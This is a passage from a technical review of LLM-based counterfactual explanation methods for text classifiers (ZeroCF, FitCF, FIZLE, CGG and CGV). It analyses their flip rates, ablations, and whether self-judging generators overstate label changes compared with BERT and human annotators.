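ZeroCF's prompt contains no worked examples, and Wang and colleagues suspected that this was why many of its rewrites failed. Examples usually have to come from people. FitCF uses ZeroCF's own rewrites instead, an idea adapted from Auto-CoT, a method that automatically builds examples of step-by-step reasoning. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns every text in the dataset into a sentence embedding $e_x$.
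2. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into $k$ clusters.
3. A script picks the texts nearest to the centre of each cluster.
4. ZeroCF rewrites them.
5. BERT labels each original and its rewrite. If the two labels are the same, the script discards the pair and tries the next-nearest text.
6. The surviving pairs go into the prompt for a new text, along with the new text's own important words.

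The k-means algorithm looks for clusters $C_1, \dots, C_k$ whose members lie close to the cluster's mean embedding $\mu_j$:

$$\min_{C_1,\dots,C_k} \; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert e_x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

The clusters are meant to spread the examples over different kinds of text, so that a mistake ZeroCF makes on one kind doesn't dominate the prompt. They need not match the labels. Wang and colleagues used twice as many examples as clusters, with 10 examples for AG News and 8 for the film-review sentences of SST2.

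If failed rewrites are discarded, collecting enough usable examples can take many attempts. On AG News, at most a quarter of Qwen2.5-72B's ZeroCF rewrites flipped the label when the same model classified them. If the rate were similar with BERT as the classifier, ten usable examples would require about forty attempts.

So BERT influences the final rewrite through both the important words and the choice of examples but, as in ZeroCF, doesn't check that rewrite.

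The FitCF prompt also specifies a target label, though the paper doesn't explain how to choose one from AG News's three alternatives. FitCF is hard to compare with ZeroCF on AG News because it adds both the examples and the target label. SST2 has only two labels, so the target label adds no information there, and any improvement more likely comes from the examples.

Each example consists of an original text and its rewrite, without their labels or the important words that ZeroCF used. A generator can learn from these pairs roughly how much to change and in what style, but not how to use a word list, because no example shows a list with the edit it led to.

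### How often the labels flipped

Wang and colleagues tested both methods with Llama3-8B, from Meta, and with Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, both compressed to four bits per weight. All three date from 2024, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to current models. The classifiers behind the word lists were ready-made BERT models with accuracies of 93.0% on AG News and 92.3% on SST2. The generator judged its own rewrites, by answering yes or no to whether the category had changed, so these flip rates don't show how often BERT's prediction changed. (In *iFlip*, Wang and colleagues use BERT as the judge.)

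In the rows for the attribution methods, ZeroCF's result comes first and FitCF's second. Edit distances are in words, as for MiCE.

| Generator | Source of the important words | AG News: flip rate (%) | AG News: edit distance | SST2: flip rate (%) | SST2: edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | FIZLE (the generator) | 93.5 | 0.61 | 95.5 | 0.52 |
| | Gradient saliency | 93.5 / 94.5 | 0.38 / 0.21 | 97.5 / 99.8 | 0.46 / 0.47 |
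| | Integrated Gradients | 95.5 / 96.0 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 99.5 / 100.0 | 0.42 / 0.48 |
| | LIME | 97.5 / 95.5 | 0.39 / 0.19 | 97.0 / 100.0 | 0.42 / 0.48 |
| | SHAP | 98.0 / 94.0 | 0.27 / 0.21 | 94.0 / 100.0 | 0.46 / 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | FIZLE (the generator) | 49.0 | 1.14 | 86.8 | 0.66 |
| | Gradient saliency | 68.0 / 56.0 | 2.10 / 0.73 | 70.5 / 89.0 | 0.48 / 0.51 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 51.0 / 57.5 | 0.76 / 0.68 | 91.0 / 90.5 | 0.64 / 0.49 |
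| | LIME | 56.0 / 56.0 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 90.5 / 89.5 | 0.62 / 0.52 |
| | SHAP | 55.5 / 62.0 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 93.0 / 89.5 | 0.60 / 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | FIZLE (the generator) | 21.5 | 0.22 | 92.0 | 0.43 |
| | Gradient saliency | 16.7 / 77.0 | 0.21 / 0.99 | 88.5 / 96.0 | 0.34 / 0.38 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 24.5 / 42.0 | 0.22 / 0.33 | 92.0 / 95.0 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| | LIME | 23.0 / 45.0 | 0.71 / 0.35 | 85.0 / 96.5 | 0.30 / 0.41 |
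| | SHAP | 25.0 / 39.0 | 0.74 / 0.34 | 86.5 / 96.5 | 0.22 / 0.39 |

Wang and colleagues write that FitCF outperforms the older methods and ZeroCF in every setting. This is nearly true for FIZLE, since FitCF has the higher flip rate in all 24 comparisons and the smaller edit distance in 20. The four exceptions are all for Qwen2.5-72B on AG News, where FIZLE changed few words and flipped few labels. The two older baselines, Polyjuice and BAE, flipped far fewer labels than FitCF. Polyjuice flipped 18.6% on AG News and 29.0% on SST2, and BAE flipped 19.5% and 47.0% on the same datasets. But BAE made by far the smallest edits, with edit distances of 0.12 and 0.09.

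The claim doesn't hold against ZeroCF. FitCF's flip rate is higher in 17 comparisons, lower in six and tied in one. With Qwen2.5-32B on AG News, ZeroCF flipped 68% using gradient saliency, while FitCF's best result with any attribution method was 62%. But ZeroCF's edit distance in that case was 2.10, and a distance above 1 is possible only if the rewrite is longer than the original. The generator must have added a lot of text to at least some articles. Those rewrites are hardly minimal edits, so FitCF's lower flip rate may be the better result.

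FitCF flipped more labels in 17 of the 24 comparisons, but in 10 of those it also made larger edits. In the other seven it improved both measures. It flipped fewer labels in six comparisons and made smaller edits in all six, and it was never worse on both measures. Much of the difference between the methods is therefore the usual trade of larger edits for more flips. The clearest improvements on both measures are for Qwen2.5-72B on AG News, where FitCF with LIME nearly doubled the flip rate and halved the edit distance.

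Comparing ZeroCF with FIZLE is the more direct test of whether attribution helps, since neither method uses examples. ZeroCF flipped more labels in 16 of 24 comparisons, fewer in six and the same number in two, and its edits were smaller in 19. This is decent evidence for taking the words from the classifier, especially as some of FIZLE's listed words weren't in the article. But FIZLE's instructions are also different, so the source of the words may not explain the whole gap. With Qwen2.5-72B on SST2, no attribution method beat FIZLE's 92%, perhaps because a strong language model can guess sentiment words well enough without help.

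### Does it matter which attribution method supplies the words?

If the generator relied heavily on the list of important words, a poor list should lower the flip rate. Averaged over the three generators and two datasets, ZeroCF's flip rate was 75.6% with Integrated Gradients, 75.3% with SHAP, 74.8% with LIME and 72.4% with gradient saliency. FitCF averaged 85.4% with gradient saliency and between 80.2% and 80.4% with the other three methods. Gradient saliency's higher average is due to a single result, 77% with Qwen2.5-72B on AG News. Without that combination of generator and dataset, all four FitCF averages fall between 87.1% and 88.4%.

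Wang and colleagues rank the attribution methods, though the averages are so close that the rankings probably don't mean much. They favour Integrated Gradients and SHAP for ZeroCF, and LIME and Integrated Gradients for FitCF, but elsewhere they call LIME and SHAP more robust. They also report that more faithful attribution tends to go with better counterfactuals.

The small differences have at least two possible explanations. The methods may largely agree on these texts, since words like "tournament" and "shares" are obvious signs of a topic. Or the generator may make much the same edit whatever list it gets. Measuring how often the edits fell on the listed words would help to distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report this.

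Llama3-8B, the smallest generator, had the highest flip rates, and Qwen2.5-72B had by far the lowest on AG News. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the larger model understands context better and is therefore less prone to flipping labels. That could mean it writes more cautious edits or judges them more strictly, and the experiment can't separate the two because each model both wrote and judged its edits.

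FitCF's perplexity results are mostly good. With Llama3-8B on SST2, its rewrites scored between 151 and 162, compared with 205 to 265 for ZeroCF and 310 for the original sentences. But with Qwen2.5-72B on SST2, its rewrites averaged 596 using gradient saliency and 591 using SHAP, compared with 208 using Integrated Gradients. A few garbled outputs can raise an average this much, so medians would have been useful too.

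### Removing one part at a time

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of FitCF one at a time, using only Qwen2.5-72B. These are the flip rates on AG News, with edit distances in brackets:

| Attribution method | Full FitCF | No important words | Half the examples | No verification by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 77.0% (0.99) | 41.5% (0.36) | 13.5% (0.27) | 34.0% (0.33) |
| Integrated Gradients | 42.0% (0.33) | 37.5% (0.37) | 15.5% (0.27) | 40.5% (0.35) |
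| LIME | 45.0% (0.35) | 40.7% (0.35) | 18.0% (0.27) | 42.5% (0.35) |
| SHAP | 39.0% (0.34) | 37.0% (0.51) | 14.0% (0.28) | 34.0% (0.34) |

With LIME, removing the important words lowered the flip rate by 4.3 points, and skipping verification lowered it by 2.5. Using five examples instead of ten lowered it by 27 points. The pattern was the same with Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of examples matters most, and the data support this.

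The falls with gradient saliency are much larger (35.5, 63.5 and 43 points). Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that FitCF is least robust with that method, but the edit distances suggest that the full version's run with gradient saliency was unusual. Its average distance is 0.99, while every other version in the table is between 0.27 and 0.51. Qwen2.5-72B seems to have rewritten many articles almost entirely, or added a lot of text to some of them, and this stopped when any part of the method changed. A drop from such a run doesn't reveal much about how important the removed part was.

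Chance could account for most of the smaller falls. The paper doesn't state the number of test texts, but most of its flip rates are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 texts. A few are not, such as 40.68%, so some runs probably used a different number. For two independent samples of 200 texts with flip rates near 43%, the standard error of the difference is about five points. The runs presumably shared their texts, which would make the true error somewhat smaller, but a fall of two to four points is still weak evidence of a real difference.

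It's also unclear whether the ablation removed the important words from every prompt. According to the main text, FitCF ran without any important words. According to the table's caption, the words were missing when ZeroCF wrote the examples, so the final prompt may still have contained them. If they were missing everywhere, the prompts used no attribution, and the four rows are repeats of the same experiment. Their flip rates range from 37.0% to 41.5%, so repeating the experiment would change the result about as much as removing the words did. If the final prompt did contain the words, the ablation measured only how much they improve the examples, not their direct effect on the rewrite.

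On the first reading, FitCF without attribution still did much better than ZeroCF with it. On AG News, ZeroCF with LIME flipped 23% of labels, full FitCF flipped 45%, and FitCF without the important words flipped 40.7%, so about four-fifths of the gain over ZeroCF remained without attribution. The fraction is about three-quarters for Integrated Gradients and about six-sevenths for SHAP. FIZLE flipped 21.5%, far below every FitCF version without the words. For this generator and dataset, most of the improvement came from the examples or the target label, and attribution added a few percentage points at best.

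The target label alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. With five examples, FitCF still specified a target and listed important words, yet it flipped only 13.5% to 18.0% of labels. That is below ZeroCF's result for every attribution method, although ZeroCF had no target and no examples. It is strange that five examples did worse than none while ten did so much better. The examples may mainly show the model how much to change, and the first five may happen to contain very small edits. The five-example prompt did lead to smaller edits than the full one. A run with 15 or 20 examples, or with a different set of five, would have helped to settle this.

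On SST2, no single part could make much difference, since full FitCF already flipped 95% to 96.5% of labels. Removing the important words lowered the flip rate by 0 to 2.5 percentage points, halving the number of examples lowered it by 1.5 to 7, and skipping verification lowered it by 0.5 to 2.

Wang and colleagues left out two controls. One is ZeroCF without a word list, which would show what attribution contributes when the prompt has no examples. The other is a list of random words from the text. In MiCE, a comparison with random masks showed that attribution mostly made the edits smaller, and the same could be true here. With LIME and Qwen2.5-72B, however, the edit distance on AG News was 0.35 both with and without the important words.

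### What the examples look like

The paper prints five pairs used as examples for a new article about the stockbroker Charles Schwab. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the pairs with ZeroCF, one from each AG News cluster.

| Original | Main edit | Subject afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Elena Bovina wins a tennis final | "Pilot Pen tournament" becomes "International Event" | tennis |
| Housing shares and the stay-at-home economy | "Wall St.'s Nest Egg" becomes "The Olympics" | housing |
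| French kayakers win gold and bronze | "Kayak" becomes "Kayaking Competition" | kayaking |
| A Japanese utility plans to sell shares | the headline disappears, along with "said Friday it" | the share sale |
| An Afghan woman loses her first Olympic judo match | "Olympic debut" becomes "debut in international relations" | mostly judo |

A human reader would give at least four of the five the same label as before. If anything, the kayaking edit goes in the wrong direction, since "competition" is a sporting word. In the same item, the generator changed "penalty free" to "without penalty" and completed a cut-off sentence. Those are copy-editing changes, and it's hard to believe that an attribution method prompted them by ranking "penalty free" as a reason for the label.

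The paper presents these pairs as selected examples, which implies that they passed BERT's check. If so, BERT changed its label after edits that most readers would consider irrelevant. BERT may have labeled the share sale "world" because of "Japanese" in the headline, and switched to "business" once the headline was gone. The housing article mentions empty seats at the Athens Olympics, so adding a headline about the Olympics could have changed its label to "sports". Such edits would be good explanations of BERT, because they are small and reveal something unexpected about the model, but they are bad examples of how to turn a business story into a sports story, which is what the generator has to do next.

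The pairs could also be ZeroCF's output before the check, in which case the final prompt may have contained better ones. The paper's discussion slightly supports this reading, because it uses the housing article to illustrate why a strong model flips fewer labels and notes that the text is still clearly about business. But the paper doesn't report BERT's labels for any of the five.

Either way, the pairs help explain why verification mattered so little in the ablation, where including examples that had failed BERT's check lowered the flip rate by only 2.5 points with LIME. If examples that pass the check look much like examples that fail it, both give the generator about the same information.

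### Running time and stated limits

Wang and colleagues ran each model on a single graphics card, and give the following times in hours:

| Generator | AG News: ZeroCF | AG News: FitCF | SST2: ZeroCF | SST2: FitCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 8 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9 | 17 | 7 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 47 | 8 | 16 |

FitCF took between 1.2 and 2.5 times as long as ZeroCF. The paper doesn't state how many texts each figure covers or which of three types of GPU ran which model, so the computation needed per rewrite can't be worked out from the hours. Part of the extra time goes into creating the examples. As Wang and colleagues describe the method, the examples depend on the dataset and not on the text to be rewritten, so a user could create them once and reuse them. The longer prompt adds time for every text.

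Both methods also need more access to the classifier than FIZLE does, either to its weights or to its probabilities for many altered copies of each text. Someone explaining their own BERT model has this access, but the requirement can rule out a classifier that returns only a label.

The experiments cover only English texts and two fairly easy kinds of task, topic and sentiment classification. They don't include SNLI, where FIZLE's guided prompt flipped fewer labels than its naive prompt with every generator. It's therefore unknown whether attribution would help where the generator's own guesses were least useful. Wang and colleagues plan to try long-form question answering and open-ended mathematics.

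Wang and colleagues also used BERT to score the words and check the examples, and left other classifiers to future work. In principle, any competent classifier would work, and the Inseq library can compute attribution scores for generative models. No people rated the rewrites or the word lists. In another version of the paper, they add that the generators are less accurate classifiers than BERT and acknowledge that a generator may treat a label as flipped when it hasn't changed.

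## Who decides that the label has changed

A flip rate means little unless we know who or what judged the labels. The FitCF paper reports that FIZLE with Llama3-8B flipped 93.5% of AG News labels. For the same method, generator and dataset, *Truth or Twist?* reports flip rates of 60% with Llama3-8B as the judge, 39% with a fine-tuned BERT and 76% with people.

### The generator judges its own rewrite

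ZeroCF and FitCF use BERT to identify important words, but not to calculate their reported flip rates. After a rewrite is finished, the generator receives a new prompt with the dataset's categories, the original text and the edited text. It must answer only "yes" or "no" to whether "the predicted classifications" of the two texts differ. The flip rate is the share of "yes" answers.

The more common procedure is to run a classifier on each text separately and compare the labels. With $f$ for BERT and $L$ for the generator, the two tests are

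$$\text{separate: } \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x) \neq f(x')\bigr] \qquad\qquad \text{paired: } \mathbb{1}\bigl[L(x, x') = \text{yes}\bigr]$$

The paired test doesn't use BERT. The prompt includes no prediction for either text and doesn't specify whose predictions it refers to, so the generator's answer for a given pair doesn't depend on whether BERT changed its label.

Unlike a classifier, a paired judge also receives both texts, so it can detect which words changed and may count an obvious attempt to change the topic as a success. Because it doesn't output a label, a "yes" counts as a flip even if FitCF's target was "business" and the rewrite reads like world news.

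The information in a judge's prompt affects its verdicts. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) had language models classify their own rewrites twice, with and without the earlier conversation in the prompt. On a dataset about people's incomes, 67% of Llama-3.3-70B's rewrites reached the target label without the conversation and 99% with it. On a set of hypothetical decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, including the conversation lowered the share from 90% to 77%. ZeroCF's judge is given the original text, not the earlier conversation, so the effect there could differ in size and go in either direction.

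The yes/no format probably doesn't explain Llama3-8B's high score. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) put the same questions about legal texts to five models in several formats. In English, Llama-3.1-8B chose the second of two named options 479 times out of 3,394, but when the question was yes/no, it gave the equivalent answer, "no", 1,391 times. In the FitCF prompt, "no" means that the label hasn't changed, so a similar bias toward "no" would lower the flip rate.

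A model might also be biased towards its own counterfactuals. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that GPT-4 strongly preferred its own, possibly because safety training had kept harmful content out of them. That explanation would hardly apply to sports news. Not every model rates its own counterfactuals highly, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 21.5% of its own FIZLE rewrites on AG News.

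### The defence from accuracy

Wang and colleagues defend their choice of judge by arguing that BERT and the language models classify about equally well. They therefore expect the same trend in flip rates and the same conclusions with either judge.

| Model | Accuracy on AG News | Accuracy on SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 72.4% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.7% | 94.6% |
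| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1% | 94.3% |

The premise is reasonable for SST2 but wrong for AG News, where the language models make roughly three to four times as many errors as BERT. BERT's accuracy there is 20.6 percentage points higher than Llama3-8B's, so if both were measured on the same articles, the two models must disagree on at least 20.6% of them.

Even equal accuracy wouldn't make two classifiers interchangeable for deciding whether a label has changed, because accuracy on ordinary articles is a poor guide to how they classify a half-converted one, such as a tennis report with a few business terms. The earlier toy classifiers $A$ and $B$ might do equally well on ordinary reviews, but replacing "brilliant" with "tedious" changes only $A$'s prediction.

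The defence is more plausible for rankings than for the flip rates themselves, because a judge that overcounted flips equally for every method would leave their order unchanged. But the average flip rates for the four attribution methods mostly differed by a few points or less, so a small difference in overcounting between methods could reorder them.

### FIZLE in two papers

In FIZLE's own paper, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the guided prompt with Llama 3 8B on AG News and got a flip rate of 47.5%, barely half of the 93.5% in the FitCF paper. The judge is only one of the differences between the two tests:

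| | FitCF paper | FIZLE's own paper |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| Judge | Llama3-8B, given both texts at once | DistilBERT, given each text separately |
| Generator | Llama3-8B; the model list links to the base version | the Instruct version |
| Texts | no stated restriction | only texts that DistilBERT labeled correctly |
| Edit distance | 0.61, counted in words | 0.20, counted in characters |

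The prompts and sampling settings may also differ. The edit distances aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the generator rewrote more of each article in the FitCF experiment, which could raise the flip rate even with the same judge. With the naive prompt, the same generator had an edit distance of 0.51 in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, and DistilBERT changed its label for 75.4% of the rewrites. That increase equals 28 of the 46 percentage points between the two papers' flip rates.

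The comparison is consistent with a lenient judge but doesn't prove that the judge was lenient. The same is true of the results in *iFlip*. Wang and colleagues used BERT as the judge, and the naive prompt flipped only 16% to 42% of AG News labels, but they also used three other generators. Isolating the judge's effect requires having several judges assess the same rewrites.

### Several judges for the same rewrites

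Wang and colleagues did this in *Truth or Twist?*. They used Qwen2.5 in three sizes (7B, 14B and 32B) and Llama3 in two (8B and 70B) to write counterfactuals for AG News, SST2 and SNLI, with both FIZLE and the older three-step procedure. Fifteen models served as judges, seven for each generator. They fall into five groups by their relationship to the generator:

- **Same model:** the generator itself.
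- **Same family:** another size of Qwen2.5 or Llama3.
- **Distilled:** a model with the generator's size and architecture, fine-tuned on text from the stronger DeepSeek-R1.
- **Independent, fine-tuned:** BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, both trained on the dataset in question.
- **Independent, not fine-tuned:** Phi4-14B from Microsoft and Mistral-Large from the French company Mistral.

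The paper wrongly lists FIZLE and the three-step procedure as examples of work in which the generator judged its own output. In both cases, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reran the classifier being explained.

Each language model judge classified only the rewrite, which counted as a flip if the judge's category differed from the original text's label in the dataset. A judge's ordinary mistakes can therefore count as flips. Llama3-8B misclassifies about 28% of AG News articles, so its flip rate on unedited articles would be about 28%. FIZLE's own test avoids this problem by comparing DistilBERT's labels before and after the edit.

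For the human standard, Wang and colleagues drew 45 rewrites for each generator and dataset and recruited 90 native English speakers. At least two people chose the best label for each rewrite. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If there was no majority, the researchers picked the label themselves, so with two annotators they would have settled every disagreement. The stated numbers are also not quite consistent, because 90 people labeling 15 texts each produce 1,350 labels, which is two per rewrite for one method, but the paper gives human results for two methods.

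The flip rates for FIZLE on AG News are below. The paper gives the difference between each judge's result and the human result, so the models' rates here were calculated by subtraction.

| Generator | Generator as judge | BERT | Phi4-14B | Mistral-Large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 35.4% | 60.8% | 31.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.2% | 38.4% | 69.6% | 57.4% | 84.4% |
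| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 52.6% | 66.2% | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 60.2% | 39.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 75.6% |
| Llama3-70B | 62.6% | 46.2% | 63.6% | 52.8% | 64.4% |

Flip rates are 16 to 25 points lower when BERT judges the counterfactuals than when the generators judge their own. The same BERT model supplied ZeroCF's important words for AG News, so this gap is the best available evidence that self-judging overstates how often BERT's prediction changes. Some of the gap may come from the language models' ordinary classification errors.

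The table also gives the accuracy defence some support. BERT and the self-judging generators rank the five generators similarly, with Qwen2.5-32B first and Qwen2.5-7B last. People rank them almost in reverse, though each human rate is based on 45 texts and has a standard error of six or seven points.

No simple correction would turn a model's flip rate into a human one, because the direction of the gap depends on the dataset. On SST2, people judged that 42% of Llama3-70B's FIZLE rewrites had changed label, compared with 86% for the generator and 79% for BERT. On SNLI, the human rate was 100% for every generator and both methods, while the models' rates ranged from 38% to 86%. Wang and colleagues suggest that keywords in the rewrites swayed the annotators. But it's hard to believe that all 450 rewrites changed label, particularly when annotators often disagreed about what the label was. The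 100% rate may be a product of the task or the scoring.

### Which judge agreed best with people

For each generator, dataset and method, Wang and colleagues recorded which judge's flip rate was closest to the human rate and which was furthest from it. For each relationship, they then divided the closest count by the furthest count. The ratio was 2.17 for independent models without fine-tuning, 0.83 for distilled models and 0.54 for independent models with fine-tuning. Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa were among the most accurate classifiers on the original texts, so high accuracy didn't make a model a good substitute for human judges.

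The winning group performed inconsistently, though. With the three-step procedure, Mistral-Large was closest to the human rates for four of the five generators on SST2, but furthest from them for all five on SNLI, by 48 to 62 points. Many of the other comparisons differed by only a point or two, far less than the uncertainty in the human rates.

Even the best judge differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that fully automatic labeling isn't good enough and people need to be involved. This gap may understate the disagreement, because it compares overall rates rather than verdicts on individual texts. When a model and a group of people each accept half of the rewrites, the gap is zero even if they accept opposite halves.

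The earlier rewrite about the pitcher Randy Johnson shows why such cases are hard. The written reasoning from the distilled version of Llama3-70B first favoured "sports" because of Johnson's baseball career, then changed to "business" because "National Exchange" could be a stock exchange. Wang and colleagues think people could also choose either label, depending on whether they recognise Johnson or notice the financial terms first.

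### A new label for people or for the classifier

Counterfactuals need a new true label when used as training data, but a new prediction when used as explanations. *Truth or Twist?* is mainly about training data, and Wang and colleagues note this difference in a footnote. Definitions in the field vary. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, requires a counterfactual to have a different true label and classifies edits as adversarial if they keep the true label. *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) requires the classifier being explained to predict the new label with confidence above a chosen threshold.

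The two questions can have different answers for the same rewrite:

| | BERT changes its label | BERT keeps its label |
|---|---|---|
| **People change the label** | useful as an explanation and as training data | useful as training data or as a test of BERT, but not an explanation of its prediction |
| **People keep the label** | evidence of what BERT relies on, but harmful as training data if it carries the new label | a failed rewrite |

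If removing the headline changed BERT's label for the Japanese share sale article from "world" to "business", that edit would belong in the lower left cell. A human judge would reject the edit, which would also discard the evidence that BERT had relied on the headline.

People are the right judges for training data, because the classifier is meant to learn the labels people would give. It is less clear whether a judge that agrees better with people also provides better automatic labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned new BERT models on 500 original texts plus their FIZLE rewrites, with labels from each judge in turn. On the ordinary AG News test set, accuracy rose from 76.6% without the rewrites to between 77.4% and 88.1% with them. Labels from the fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa gave the highest accuracy for nine of the ten combinations of generator and dataset, which contradicts the paper's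 claim that independent models without fine-tuning gave the best results on AG News and SST2.

Wang and colleagues suggest that those labels worked well because the judges and the new models have similar architectures. Another likely reason is that both judges had learned from the dataset's training examples, so their labels passed on some of that knowledge. Such labels would then be less useful for a new task, where no classifier has been trained yet.

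The results on the human-labeled rewrites are worse. Accuracy on the AG News rewrites was 30.7% without the extra training data, and adding the data lowered it for all 35 combinations of generator and judge. Accuracy rose for every combination on SST2, and the results on SNLI were mixed. Across generators and judges, closer agreement with people correlated only moderately with higher accuracy on these rewrites for AG News (a rank correlation of 0.41) and weakly for the other two datasets.

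When a counterfactual is meant to explain a model, that model's prediction has to determine whether the label has changed, however poorly the model agrees with people, because its mistakes are part of the behaviour being explained. In ZeroCF and FitCF, this check would take only one more BERT run per rewrite, since BERT has already labeled the original text. FitCF already uses BERT this way to select its worked examples. People can still assess whether a flip makes sense, but they can't tell from reading the rewrite whether BERT's prediction changed.

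## CGG and CGV: attribution before writing compared with checking afterwards

Running the classifier on finished rewrites takes little compute, and it can help select rewrites as well as measure the flip rate. A user can ask the generator for several rewrites, run the classifier on each, and keep one that flips the label. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, compared this approach with one like ZeroCF's, which puts important words into the prompt before the generator writes anything. They also combined the two, so their results show how much attribution adds when the classifier already checks the rewrites.

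### Two ways of using the classifier

In CGG (classifier-guided generation), a script computes gradient saliency for the classifier's prediction and puts the 25% of words with the highest saliency into the prompt, most important first. The prompt also contains the text, its predicted label, a target label and one worked example. The generator then produces one rewrite.

CGV (classifier-guided validation) uses no attribution. The generator writes five or ten candidates from a prompt without a word list, and the classifier labels them all. If $C$ is the set of candidates, $y'$ the target label and $d$ the edit distance, CGV returns

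$$x' = \arg\min_{c \in C}\; d(x, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c) = y'$$

This is the constrained search that defines a counterfactual, restricted to the few texts the generator wrote. If the classifier gives none of them the target label, CGV fails on that input. In the combined method, CGGV, the generator writes its candidates from the CGG prompt, and the classifier chooses among them in the same way.

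CGG's prompt is stricter than ZeroCF's, under which the generator only has to consider the important words. In CGG, the generator "must change" them, but must also make as few edits as possible. These instructions conflict when the list of important words covers a quarter of the text. One prompt in the paper lists 50 words to change in a horror film review of about 200 words. The list includes "worst", "dull" and "idiotic", but also "daughter", "axe" and "plants".

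### Both methods on one sentence pair

Another prompt in the paper contains a pair from SNLI. The premise describes a man who has a beard and is talking on a cellphone. Next to him is someone "who is lying down on the street". The hypothesis is that one man is prone on the street and another is standing next to him. The generator has to change the label from entailment to neutral by editing only the premise.

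CGG's list for this pair is "cellphone", "lying", "beard" and "talking". Suppose the generator returns "A man is chatting on the phone and standing next to someone who is lying down on the street." This sentence changes or removes three of the four words, but the person is still lying down, so the label should still be entailment.

For CGV, suppose the generator writes five candidates without a list, and BERT labels them as follows:

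| Change to the premise | Edit distance in words | BERT's label |
|---|---|---|
| "cellphone" becomes "phone" | 1 | entailment |
| "beard" becomes "moustache" | 1 | entailment |
| "next to" becomes "far from" | 2 | contradiction |
| "lying down" becomes "resting" | 2 | neutral |
| "who is lying down" disappears | 4 | neutral |

Two candidates reach the target, and CGV returns the closer one, in which someone is resting on the street. That edit replaces "lying", the second word on CGG's list, although the generator never received the list.

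### How often the labels flipped

Nguyen and colleagues ran the tests on the datasets and classifiers from their earlier benchmark, *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024). The benchmark has 488 IMDB reviews, which a BERT model classifies with 89% accuracy, and a set of SNLI pairs with its own BERT model. The classifier being explained also judges the rewrites, which is appropriate when the rewrites are meant as explanations. The generators date from 2023 and 2024. In the table, edit distance is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or substituted, not divided by the length of the text.

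| Generator | Method | IMDB: flip rate (%) | IMDB: edit distance | SNLI: flip rate (%) | SNLI: edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | CGG | 86 | 90.6 | 40 | 6.4 |
| | CGV | 94 | 65.5 | 70 | 4.0 |
| | CGGV | 97 | 64.0 | 65 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | CGG | 94 | 45.4 | 40 | 4.4 |
| | CGV | 99 | 34.6 | 84 | 3.7 |
| | CGGV | 100 | 32.7 | 73 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | CGG | 97 | 43.9 | 44 | 3.8 |
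| | CGV | 99 | 34.5 | 75 | 3.1 |
| | CGGV | 99 | 36.6 | 63 | 3.1 |

CGV flipped more labels than CGG and made smaller edits in all six comparisons. It avoids the usual trade-off between flipping labels and keeping edits small because it selects rewrites for both, but it needs five or ten times as many rewrites.

Without any guidance, Llama-3.1 flipped 93% of labels on IMDB and 45% on SNLI. Adding the word list raised the IMDB rate by one percentage point, or about five reviews, which could easily be chance, and lowered the SNLI rate by five points. (In *iFlip*, Wang and colleagues also found that CGG flipped fewer SNLI labels than FIZLE's naive prompt with all three of their generators.) Checking the candidates without using the list raised the SNLI flip rate to 84%, but adding the list lowered it to 73%.

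The older methods in the comparison were MiCE, CREST and FLARE, the three-step prompting procedure. Nguyen and colleagues report that guidance from the classifier improved the language models enough that some surpassed these methods. On IMDB, MiCE flipped every label in its own tests, which left little room to beat it on flips. CGV's advantage there is mostly that it is simpler, since it needs no fine-tuned editor and at most ten rewrites. Ross and colleagues report that each round of MiCE edits after the first takes 180 generated sequences and as many runs of the classifier. SNLI is a harder test for the trained methods. When Treviso and colleagues evaluated CREST on it, they left out the neutral pairs because their meaning is subtle.

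More worked examples didn't help CGG much, whereas the number of examples mattered most in the FitCF ablation. With Llama-3.1 on SNLI, CGG flipped 40% of labels with one example, 38% with five and 40% with ten. On IMDB, extra examples mainly made the edits smaller. For Llama-2, going from one example to five reduced CGG's edit distance from 90.6 to 35.2 tokens, but also lowered its flip rate from 86% to 77%. Ten examples didn't fit in Llama-2's context of 4,096 tokens.

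### A different ranking for training data

Nguyen and colleagues also added the rewrites to a training set, trained new BERT classifiers on it, and tested them on SNLI counterfactuals written by crowdworkers. Accuracy was 50% without added data, 55% with FLARE's rewrites, 61% with MiCE's and 71% with human-written counterfactuals.

| Generator | Unguided | CGG | CGV | CGGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
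| Llama-2 | 53% | 63% | 63% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1 | 55% | 65% | 54% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 62% | 49% | 62% |

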